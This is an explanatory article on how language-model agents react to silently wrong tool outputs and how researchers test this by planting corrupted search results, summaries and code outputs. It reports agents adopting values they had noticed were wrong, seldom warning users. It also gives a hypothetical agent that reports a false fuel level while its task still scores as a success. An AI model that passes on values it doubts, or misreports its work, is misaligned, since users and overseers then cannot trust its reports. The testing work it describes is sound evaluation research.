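# How language-model agents handle wrong tool outputs, and when they should trust a tool over their own knowledge

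## What can go wrong between a tool and an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it answers. The tools may be calculators, search engines, databases, physics simulators or specialist predictors, which are models trained for one narrow task, such as predicting how well a compound dissolves in water. Tools give the model things it lacks, such as today's prices or dependable arithmetic on large numbers. But a tool can return a wrong value without any error message, and the agent may then build its answer on that value. An agent can also reject a correct value because it conflicts with the model's internal knowledge, which is what the model can answer from its weights without a tool (research papers usually call this "parametric knowledge" or "memory").

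### The agent loop

The model itself never runs anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out who does what. The developer writes a schema for each tool, a short formal description of its name and the arguments it takes. After that the exchange goes as follows:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's question and the list of tools.
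2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model and adds the tool's result at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops requesting tools.

In step 4, the agent receives the tool return, which is the text or number the tool produces. It is usually plain. For example, the weather tool in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* returns the string "15 degrees", and the multiplication tool in *Chat template utilities*, part of Hugging Face's open-source software for language models, returns "6".

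Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of tool errors in online retail, write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent $A$ has the user's question $q$, a history $h_t$ and a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, and from these it picks an action, $a_t = A(q, h_t, \mathcal{T})$. The environment $E$ answers that action with an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$. Both then go onto the end of the history (the sign $\oplus$ means "append"):

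$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

An agent adds every tool output to its history, whether the output is right or wrong, and every later action depends on that history.

The model receives the history as one long run of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that all models of this kind, with or without chat training, continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Markers in the sequence show which text came from a tool, but not how far to trust it. "15 degrees" is the same text whether it comes from a well-kept weather station or a broken one, and the model cannot inspect the tool to find out which, because it receives only the tool's schema and what the tool returns.

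The common formats have room for a few labels. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting tools to models, and an example in its *Tools* (2026) pairs a New York weather report of 72°F with an `isError` flag set to false. The flag means only that the call did not fail, so the temperature could still be wrong. The specification also allows optional notes on a return's intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified, none of which concerns accuracy. A developer could make the tool write "15 ± 2 degrees", but the "± 2" would be more text from the same tool.

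### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault is a tool failure that comes with an explicit error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the tool no longer exists. In a silent fault, the call succeeds and the output is well formed but wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an example from video recommendation. A user mainly watches local football, and one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update that gives the word "blockchain" too much weight, the profile tool returns "blockchain" as the user's interest where it used to return "local sports". The label is valid and correctly formatted, so nothing signals a failure.

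Agents respond very differently to loud and silent faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault per run. Three kinds of fault were loud (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter). In the fourth, silent kind, the software shifted a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Agents treated the return as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with a loud fault and in 58.8% of those with a silent one. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although the faults call for quite different responses, so Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error channel and much less to the content. A second language model scored the runs from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. The six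 models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3) were also not the strongest of 2026, but Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering of loud and silent faults in all ten of their models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The developer partly determines whether a fault is loud or silent. In Anthropic's format, the error flag is optional and a result with no content is valid. If the weather service goes down and the code around it catches the exception and returns yesterday's temperature, a loud fault becomes a silent one. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes between tool errors, which the model reads and can recover from, and protocol errors, which by design never reach the model.

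A tool can also return incomplete data, which a developer may not think of as a wrong value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that partial data led agents to state results they had never obtained in up to 38% of runs, whereas outright denials mostly led them to admit failure.

A tool fault is silent if it raises no error, even when the returned value is absurd. The wrong value may be plausible, like the "blockchain" label, or impossible, like a fuel level greater than the tank can hold. Software passes along an impossible value just as easily if its format is right. The Model Context Protocol's example of an output schema requires a weather tool to return a temperature in Celsius and a humidity percentage, but it requires only that both be numbers. A temperature of −400 °C, which is below absolute zero, and a humidity of 650% would both satisfy it. A fixed rule can catch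 an impossible value without anyone knowing the true one, but exposing a plausible wrong value takes some outside evidence. Zhang and colleagues include only plausible values in their benchmark, while Kraishan's alterations could produce either kind, so their detection rates measure different things.

### When a wrong return matters, and where it comes from

Not every wrong return is worth catching. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, give a definition that leaves the harmless ones out. Write $o$ for the tool's output and $o^*$ for the output a perfect tool would have given. Let $d(o, o^*)$ be the distance between them, $\hat{y}$ the agent's final answer, and $s_{\text{task}}$ the score of that answer on the task. An error is critical when the distance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ beyond which the task suffers:

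$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Their example is a household robot whose object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. If the robot's task involves the tomato, the mistake ruins the task, whereas a mistake about the bread on the same counter would do much less harm.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both clear a 60-second cut-off, so swapping one for the other changes nothing downstream. A language-model judge rated about a third of the numeric errors in their benchmark harmless in this way. The example also shows a weakness in the definition, because when a decision depends on a cut-off, no single distance $\epsilon$ separates harmless errors from critical ones. Here an error of 13 seconds has no effect, but an error of 2 seconds, from 59 to 61, flips the result.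 Anyone applying the definition has to work out the threshold from the decision that uses the number.

Sun and colleagues then trace a bad output to three possible sources. The tool's input $i$ may be wrong, the context $c$ may be wrong or incomplete, or the tool itself, $t_\theta$, may err on a perfectly good input. If all three are close enough to their ideal values, the output is too:

$$d(i, i^*) < \epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c, c^*) < \epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t_\theta, t_{\theta^*}) < \epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o, o^*) < \epsilon$$

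A correct output does not prove that everything behind it was correct, because two errors can cancel. A program that reads text from photographs gets a bad input when the photo is blurry, and makes its own error when it misreads a sharp one. A search engine may receive an ambiguous query or have an incomplete database. A robot lacks context when it plans a route to a cup that is inside a closed cupboard. Sun and colleagues list no errors of the tool itself for calculators and code interpreters, where the fault is normally in the model's input. Learned tools, by contrast, can go wrong on good input without giving an error message.

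An agent facing a silent fault therefore has to detect that the output is critically wrong, identify whether the input, the context or a particular tool is at fault, and plan a recovery. The recovery depends on the source of the fault. If the input is bad or the context is thin, the agent can refine it by rewriting the query or gathering more information. If the tool itself is wrong, rewriting the query won't help, and the agent needs a different tool, a combination of several predictions or a human. To detect faults, Sun and colleagues suggest looking for conflict between tools or inconsistency over repeated trials, though repeated trials won't expose a predictor that gives the same wrong number every time.

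They also overstate the value of an explicit error signal when they remark that it can remove all three problems. In Kraishan's runs, agents noticed a missing tool 91.2% of the time but reached the same end state as a fault-free run in only 39.9% of cases, whereas two fault-free runs agreed in 63.3%. Agents could detect the fault from the error message, but they still had to find another way to do the work.

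### Four outcomes

A return is either right or wrong, and the agent either uses it or does not.

| | Agent accepts the return | Agent rejects the return |
|---|---|---|
| **Return is correct** | Correct acceptance: the tool did its job | Wrongful rejection: the agent discards a good value for its own expectation |
| **Return is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance: the error goes into the answer | Correct rejection: the agent still needs a value from somewhere else |

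A test that gives an agent only wrong outputs covers just the bottom row. An agent that rejects everything would get a perfect score, though it would be no more useful than an agent without tools. Sun and colleagues guarded against this when they asked models to accept or reject the output of a deliberately broken calculator. They mixed 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones, so rejecting everything would score 50%. This balance mattered because, when they added warnings that the tool might err, the smaller models went from accepting too many results to rejecting too many, including correct ones. In a second test, with the household robot's object detector, models rejected many outputs whose only mistakes didn't affect the task.

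The harm from wrongful rejection depends on how often the tool is right, and a balanced test does not show this effect. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that this rate and the 58.8% for silent faults held for every call to a tool that is wrong once in a hundred calls. Over 1,000 calls, the agent would flag about 6 of the 10 wrong returns and about 265 of the 990 right ones. Reporting a problem is milder than discarding the value, so those 265 flags would not all be wrongful rejections. But if the agent did discard every value it flagged, it would lose about 45 good values for each bad one it caught. Evaluations need to report both error rates together, with an estimate of how often the tool fails.

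### Catching a wrong product without doing the sum

People often catch a wrong result without knowing the right one. Sun and colleagues use the example of 120 × 131, which is 15,720. Someone who has not worked it out can still expect, from the inputs alone, that the answer will be around 10,000 and end in zero.

Both factors lie between 100 and 200, so their product must lie between 10,000 and 40,000. It must also be positive, because both factors are positive, and it must end in zero, because every whole-number multiple of 120 does.

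| Return | Magnitude | Sign | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157,200 | fails | passes | passes |
| −15,720 | passes (ignoring the sign) | fails | passes |
| 15,726 | passes | passes | fails |
| 15,840 | passes | passes | passes |

Each of the first three wrong returns fails exactly one check, so leaving out any check lets one of them go undetected. None of the three looks odd by itself. For example, only a comparison with its inputs shows that 157,200 is impossible.

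The value in the last row passes every check. It is the product of 120 and 132, which a working calculator returns if the agent mistypes one digit, so the error is in the input. It is twenty times further from the correct answer than 15,726, which the last-digit check catches. A result that passes these checks can therefore still be wrong, and the error can be large.

### A predictor outside its range

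Even these shortcuts can fail with scientific tools. Suppose developers trained and tested a solubility predictor on drug-like molecules weighing less than 500 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom). That range is part of its validity domain, the range of inputs on which someone has shown it to work. An agent sends it a ring-shaped peptide of 1,200 daltons. The predictor converts the molecule into a list of numbers, as it does with every molecule, puts the list through its formula and returns −3.2. This is the base-10 logarithm of the solubility in moles per litre, so the predicted solubility is about 0.63 millimoles per litre of water.

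Many ordinary drugs have log solubilities near the tool's prediction of −3.2. The output is a number, as the schema requires, and the error flag is false. But if the true value is −5.2, the predicted solubility is too high by a factor of 100. If the agent then plans an experiment at 0.5 millimoles per litre, nearly all of the compound will remain undissolved. The same error would be harmless if the question were whether the solubility exceeds one micromole per litre, because both values are above that threshold.

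In Sun and colleagues' terms, the context may be complete and the input correctly describes the right molecule, but the tool itself fails. The agent can't check the result as it could check a last digit, because no simple arithmetic relates a molecule's structure to its solubility. The useful clue is the 500-dalton limit, which appears in the predictor's documentation but not in its output. A validity check, meaning a fixed rule that code outside the model applies, could compare the molecule's weight with that limit before the agent receives the predicted solubility.

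## Testing whether an agent adopts corrupted results

A tester has to plant a wrong value, like the solubility above, to find out whether an agent would act on it. Natural silent faults are hard to use for this because nothing in the logs marks them and often nobody knows the correct value. A tester who plants the error knows both the correct value and the wrong one in advance.

### The procedure

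1. Run the tool on each question and record a return that is known to be correct.
2. Change only the content that bears on the answer. If a solubility predictor returned −5.2, the tester might write −3.2 and leave the molecule's name, the units and the format alone.
3. Give the agent the changed return in place of the real one and let it run until it answers.
4. Score whether the changed content reaches the final answer. It may arrive in another form, since an agent that accepts −3.2 may report 0.63 millimoles per litre.
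5. Run the same questions with no tool, and again with the correct returns.

The runs with correct returns show how often the agent succeeds when nothing is wrong. Without them, a tester may blame the planted error for failures that would have happened anyway. The runs with no tool show what the agent could have answered from its own knowledge. Each question needs more than one run, because Kraishan found that even two fault-free runs often end differently.

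Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, define two rates for the scoring. For each run $r$, let $e_r$ be 1 if the corrupted content reached the agent and 0 if it did not. Let $a_r$ be 1 if that content then appears in the final answer and 0 otherwise. The adoption rate is

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\sum_r e_r\, a_r}{\sum_r e_r}$$

The override rate is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, an agent that receives corrupted results on 100 questions and adopts 60 of them has an adoption rate of 60%. If it can answer 40 of the questions without a tool and adopts the corrupted result on 20 of those 40, its override rate is 50%.

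The term $e_r$ matters when agents decide for themselves whether to call a tool and what to ask it. In one of Yang and colleagues' search tests, the planted answer reached Grok 4.6 on every question but Claude Sonnet 5 on only 60% of them. Counting the other 40% as resistance would make Claude Sonnet 5 look much more careful than it was. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by forcing the tool call, which separates how a model treats what the tool returns from whether it chooses to use the tool. However, a test that forces the call can't identify an agent that would sensibly have left the tool alone.

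### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024, before they asked models only to accept or reject results. A program generated 300 equations, each with three random whole numbers and two operations drawn from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The numbers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easiest equations and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the hardest. Each prompt contained an equation, a ready-made calculator result and an instruction to refer to that result, so the models didn't call any tools themselves.

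The researchers broke the calculator in three ways. If the correct result was 25, they might replace a digit (21), add or remove digits so that the magnitude changed (205), or flip the sign (−25). They compared five models of that time on the share of equations answered correctly:

| Model | Best score without a tool | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
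| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

A correct calculator improved the accuracy of all five models, and a broken one reduced it. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. Sun and colleagues say accuracy fell up to 47 points below the best score without a tool. That matches their result for Command-R, but their figures for GPT-3.5 show a fall of 62.6 points.

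The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the best scores without a tool came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included worked examples, while the broken-calculator scores in the table came from a plainer prompt. When the researchers added reasoning and examples to the broken-calculator prompt, GPT-3.5 got 87% right, slightly above its best score without a tool, but Command-R fell to 11%. So the plainer prompt explains most of GPT-3.5's drop but not Command-R's, although the examples may have taught some models to check the calculator.

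A no-tool control needs to match the tool condition in everything except the evidence. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent's loop, prompt and available actions the same. The agent could always search, but the environment returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. The experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer (F1). GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading evidence. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 respectively. In a pilot with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with correct results, 52% with none and 14% with wrong ones.

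These models are old, but the comparison shows why the control is useful. A test with only correct and misleading evidence would have shown that GPT-4o lost 63 points, but not that it could have kept most of its score by ignoring the tool. The misleading condition was also severe, because every search returned the wrong material. When Qwen2.5-7B received misleading evidence early on but could get correct evidence from later searches, its score recovered to 39.1.

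### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues applied the test to 14 newer models, mostly small or medium-sized ones from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. They used three tools, each with its own task. In every case they planted a plausible error, labeled P1. They also tried less plausible errors, which agents adopted less often.

**Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. They wrote their own queries and received up to five real search results per query. For each question, the researchers chose one wrong answer in advance, either one that used to be correct or one easily confused with the correct answer. For example, the wrong answer to who is chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor. Another language model then rewrote the results to support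 the wrong answer and removed the correct answer wherever it appeared, even from web addresses.

In this test, the tool was a **sub-agent**, another language model that read documents for the agent. The agent had to summarise three documents per request, from a pool of 45 made up of well-known research papers, papers published after the models' training, and nineteenth-century novels. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document but not the document itself. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind current language models, described a network built on convolution instead of attention.

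**A code executor.** The agents wrote short programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The executor ran the program properly, but the researchers' software then altered every number in the output. If $o$ is the correct number, the agent received

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{\,d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

The size of the error, $p$, was between 1 and 100, and about half of the values were below 10. The direction $d$ was +1 or −1 and determined whether the number became larger or smaller. The sign $s$ was also +1 or −1, so half of the outputs had the wrong sign. If the correct number was 84 and $p$ was 20, the agent received 100.8, 70, −100.8 or −70. Every call on a given problem used the same factor.

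A language model judged the answers in the search and sub-agent tasks, and a fixed rule judged the arithmetic. The search judge agreed with a majority of human annotators on 197 of 200 answers, and its three errors were all adoptions that it missed. The sub-agent judge agreed on 119 of 126 answers, but the annotators had failed to reach a majority on another 29, so that task was harder to score. Averaged over the 14 models, the results were:

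| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted a planted search answer in about two thirds of the runs in which they received one, and in more than half of those in which they could have answered correctly without searching. The sub-agent figures are the least certain because they rest on only 45 documents, and the 95% confidence interval for the override rate is 14.9% to 40.7%. The code-executor figures are probably a little low because their denominator includes every scheduled run, including any in which the agent received no tool output. In a separate set of runs, GPT-OSS-20B answered 52 of 300 problems without receiving any output from the tool.

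Adoption rates varied widely between models. With the code executor, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. The four GPT models could solve 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems alone, yet their override rates were between 49% and 60%. Resistance to one tool's errors didn't carry over to another's, as Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 67.7% of the wrong search answers. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but not with every tool. Reasoning before answering helped both sizes of Qwen3. It reduced the share of wrong search answers that the 30-billion-parameter version adopted from 81.9% to 63.1%.

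An agent can reject a corrupted result and still answer incorrectly. In a smaller set of runs with corrupted arithmetic, Gemma-4-31B adopted the corrupted number on 28 of 100 problems, gave the right answer on 17, and gave a different wrong number on the other 55. This case is extreme because a limit of 300 tokens per turn left the model little room to work out the answer by hand. Still, testers should always report accuracy alongside the adoption rate.

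### Larger models and harder tasks

Most of the 14 models are cheaper versions of what their makers offer. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the search test with four larger models on 90 of the questions:

| Model | Accuracy without a tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
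| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

All four did better than the average of the smaller models, but they still gave up a correct answer for a wrong search result at least a third of the time. The test is too small to rank them. Each model ran once per question, and the confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 13.6% to 54.5%. With only one run without a tool, a lucky guess is also more likely to count as knowledge. The study used GPT-5.6 models only to edit and judge text, so it doesn't show whether they would resist wrong results better as agents.

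Arithmetic with one operation and questions with short answers are also simpler than most real work, so the researchers tried three harder tasks. To answer a MuSiQue question, the agent must search for two to four linked facts. In QuALITY, the agent answers a four-choice question about a long text that only its sub-agent has read. The researchers changed one decisive sentence in the sub-agent's report so that it supports a wrong choice. In GSM-Hard, the agent uses a code executor to solve school word problems with large numbers.

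They also built 54 problems that need two tools. The agent finds a literary fact, converts it to a number using a table in the question, and calculates with that number. In these problems, they corrupted both tools at once.

| Task | Corrupted return | Models | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Search results | 3 | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| QuALITY | Sub-agent's report | 7 | 94.7% | 91.9% |
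| GSM-Hard | Code output | 7 | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| Search, then code | Search results | 6 | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Search, then code | Code output | 6 | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Sub-agent, then code | Sub-agent's report | 6 | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Sub-agent, then code | Code output | 6 | 55.0% | 52.2% |

Agents almost always adopted the false claim in QuALITY, where the report was their only access to the text. With a correct report, they answered 99.2% of questions correctly. The GSM-Hard average again combines very different results, from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the two-tool problems, accuracy was above 98% with correct returns. When both returns were corrupted, it fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from a search.

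### Why agents adopt values they could correct

These results could occur because the models can't tell a wrong value from a right one, or because they can, at least sometimes, but use the tool's value anyway. Three of Yang and colleagues' findings help distinguish these explanations.

The clearest evidence comes from changing how the wrong information arrives. The researchers gave six of the models the corrupted content as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a "Context" heading. The models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code executor, compared with 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it appeared under the context heading. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the wrong numbers from the executor and none from the user. The override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2% when the number came from the user.

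The models could evidently do the arithmetic, so inability to spot a wrong number can't explain most of the 40.2%. It is less clear that they trust a tool more than a person, because an agent with an executor has different options from a model that has only a number in its prompt. The instructions also differed. With the code executor, the model was instructed to use the tool to solve the problem, while in runs without a tool it was instructed to solve the problem itself. Some of the gap may therefore come from following instructions. The runs with correct numbers support this, because accuracy was about 3 points lower when the user supplied the correct number than when the executor did. Copying the user's number would not have lowered accuracy, so the models were probably ignoring it and calculating for themselves.

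Search and sub-agent content showed no such fall. The models adopted wrong search answers in 75.4% of runs when the answers came from the tool and 77.4% when they came from the user. For sub-agent content, the figures were 39.0% and 36.7%. This is probably because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact such as who is chancellor. For builders, this means that a test which pastes values into a prompt can give a very misleading estimate of how an agent treats the same values from a tool.

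The models' reasoning traces, the working text they produce before an answer, give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined the traces of runs in which the agent had adopted the wrong value, and found that agents using the code executor had often worked out the right answer first. The larger Qwen3 reasoning model mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these runs and the correct value in 64.2%. The smaller one mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and the correct value in 73.0%.

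Such remarks were less common with search, where the two Qwen3 models mentioned a conflict in 59.3% and 49.9% of the runs in which they adopted the corrupted result. They were rarer for GPT-5.4-mini, at 4.1% with the code executor and 14.6% with search. But OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may have left out some doubts. The label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding or formatting. On a sample of search traces, the judge found nearly all the conflicts that human annotators found, plus some that they didn't.

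The traces show that noticing a conflict is sometimes not enough to stop a model from adopting a wrong number. They don't show that noticing makes no difference, because the researchers looked only at runs that ended in adoption. The larger Qwen3 reasoning model adopted just 19.2% of the wrong numbers, and it may have noticed and corrected the problem in most of the other runs.

Across the search and code tasks, including the less plausible errors, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong value warned the user that it might be wrong. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of the search runs where it adopted a wrong value. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%. The prompts required a fixed final line for the answer, but did not ask for a warning above it or prevent one.

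Agents also called their tools more often when the returns were corrupted. Yang and colleagues divided the average number of calls with corrupted returns by the average with correct ones. This ratio was above 1 for nearly every model with the code executor, but the increase was less consistent for search. Extra calls suggest that an agent has noticed something odd, but they are weaker evidence than a written remark because the agent may just want more detail.

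In this test, an extra call often couldn't help. Running the same program again returned the same wrong number, which could look like confirmation, and searching again returned more results from which the researchers had removed the correct answer. A better way to check the executor was to run a program that printed 2 + 2, because the fault altered every number and the result would almost always have been something other than 4. Counting calls doesn't distinguish such a check from repetition, so a tester who wants to know whether an agent investigates well has to read its calls.

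### When adopting a wrong value is reasonable

The adoption rate for planted search answers rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones. Similarly, agents adopted false claims about papers published after their training in 55.4% of cases, against 24.0% for well-known older papers. Some of this is sensible, since an agent that searches for who holds an office today and finds five results that agree has good reason to believe them.

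For some questions, the wrong answer may match the one the model would give on its own. A model whose training data ended while Olaf Scholz was chancellor would name him without searching, so a corrupted result that also names him doesn't change its answer. This run counts toward the adoption rate as a failure to resist the tool, but the override rate excludes it because the model would have answered incorrectly without the tool.

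The override rate was similar for facts that never change (53.9%), change slowly (53.6%) and change fast (56.1%), so the need for fresh information can't account for all of the problem. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that will not change, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

Even the override rate assumes that the model had grounds to prefer its own answer. The tester knows which answers were correct, but the agent does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's own answer is right with probability $q$ and the search result with probability $r$, independently of each other. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the search result is

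$$\frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q) + q(1-r)}$$

This is above one half whenever $r$ is greater than $q$. Models in the search test had an average $q$ of 0.547. If ordinary search results are right 95% of the time, the search would be right in about 94% of such disagreements. In the corrupted runs the search result was always wrong, but the agent was not told that it was in such a run.

The calculation uses an average, but a careful agent would use its confidence in the particular answer. $q$ should be close to 1 for Laika, but it may be much lower for other questions that count towards the override rate. A model that guesses at random and independently on four-choice QuALITY questions will be right in at least two of three attempts on about 16% of them. Models averaged only 40.3% on QuALITY without the sub-agent's report, so some of the answers that the false reports overrode were probably guesses. Replacing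 a guess with a report from a sub-agent that has read the text is not a mistake. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because a model can work out the value itself, and the Qwen3 traces show that it often had. The argument from probabilities also concerns only which value to use, so an agent that reasonably sides with its tool can still mention that it expected a different answer.

An agent may agree with a tool because the tool is more accurate, so high agreement alone doesn't prove overreliance. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a trained predictor that sorts research papers into subject categories using the citations between them, and left its output uncorrupted. The largest model gave the same answer as the predictor in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, and the same answer it gave without any tool in only 17% to 37%. But the predictor was more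 accurate than the model alone in all three groups of papers compared, for example 71% against 42% in the group where neighbouring papers mostly shared a category. The prompt had also told the agent to consult its tools. Simply trusting its own answers more would have made the agent less accurate, but choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points.

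## Following a silent fault through a multi-step task

An adoption test compares one planted value with one final answer. In a longer task, the agent reads many tool outputs, acts on some and can request more, so a wrong value may cause an error several steps later or never affect the result. Suppose an agent has to read a car's fuel gauge, fill the tank and message the driver, and the gauge tool returns 30 litres when the tank holds 40. One agent believes the figure and orders ten litres too many. Another doubts it, spends its remaining steps looking for a second gauge and never orders any fuel. Both runs count as failures in a task-success score, but the first agent needs to get better at spotting wrong values and the second at responding to them. A third agent chooses "fill until full", which works at any fuel level, and then tells the driver that the tank had held 30 litres. If the score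 covers only the state of the car, this run counts as a success despite the false message.

### Recording four things instead of one

For each run with a fault, Kraishan recorded four things separately:

1. Noticing: whether the agent's next words treat the return as a problem.
2. Changing plan: whether its next action uses a different tool or different arguments from the faulty call.
3. Recovering: whether the task ends in the state that the same model reaches without a fault.
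4. Repeating: whether the agent goes on to call the same tool at least three times in a row.

The language model that judged whether agents noticed a fault was not told which runs contained one. Kraishan also coded 92 runs by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them.

Software worked out the other three from the logs. For recovery, it compared the data that the tools held at the end of the run, such as bookings, files and balances, with the same data after a fault-free run. If the fault-free data has $n$ fields and $m$ of them have the same value in the run with the fault, the agreement is

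$$A = \frac{m}{n}$$

A run counts as recovered only if $A = 1$, so one differing field fails it. Each run is compared with the model's own fault-free run, not with a correct solution, because otherwise a model that could never do the task would appear bad at recovering from faults.

### One fault in an otherwise working task

Kraishan's 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose tools are small Python programs that simulate things like a file system, a trading account or a car. The user typically sends five messages, and the agent works on each until it stops calling tools. Once the step number reaches half the number of user messages, the injection software puts one fault into the next suitable call. The faults came early, at a median of step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions take about 7 calls.

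Every later call works normally. A silent fault changes only what the agent reads and leaves the tool's data correct, so repeating the call would return the right value.

Six models ran each of 24 tasks twice under five conditions (four faults and a no-fault control), for 1,440 trials. The two Claude models ran another 480 trials with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. In some trials the fault never occurred because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and excluding these left 1,694 to analyse.

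| Condition | Noticed a problem | Recovered | Same tool three times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

The 91.3% detection rate is for the three loud faults combined. Timeouts and silent corruption make the fairest comparison because both typically occurred at step 2, and their detection rates differ by 33 percentage points. The rate for silent corruption is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 71.2%) because it is based on only 24 tasks.

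The complaint rate was 26.8% when nothing was wrong, so some of the complaints in the 58.8% would presumably have occurred anyway. Silent corruption raised the rate by only 32 points, half as much as loud faults did.

After a fault, agents often called the same tool again, but usually with new arguments. They made the identical call three or more times in a row in fewer than 2% of the runs with a fault.

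### Reasoning models noticed less and changed plan more

The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which can write out its thinking before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family. Kraishan compared the two models in each pair on the same task with the same fault. The table gives the reasoning model's rate minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points.

| Family | Noticing | Changing plan | Recovering |
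|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The small difference in recovery could easily be chance. Much of the rest comes from Qwen, the only family with a clear difference in changing plan by itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never ran.

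One explanation is that thinking helps a model find another action more than it helps the model check a number. But the way Kraishan measured noticing could produce the same pattern. A reasoning model might work out its doubts in its thinking, leave them out of its next message and do something else, which would count as changing plan without noticing. The reasoning traces in the adoption tests did contain many doubts like this. So these results are a reason not to assume that reasoning models are safer, but they don't prove that these models overlook more errors.

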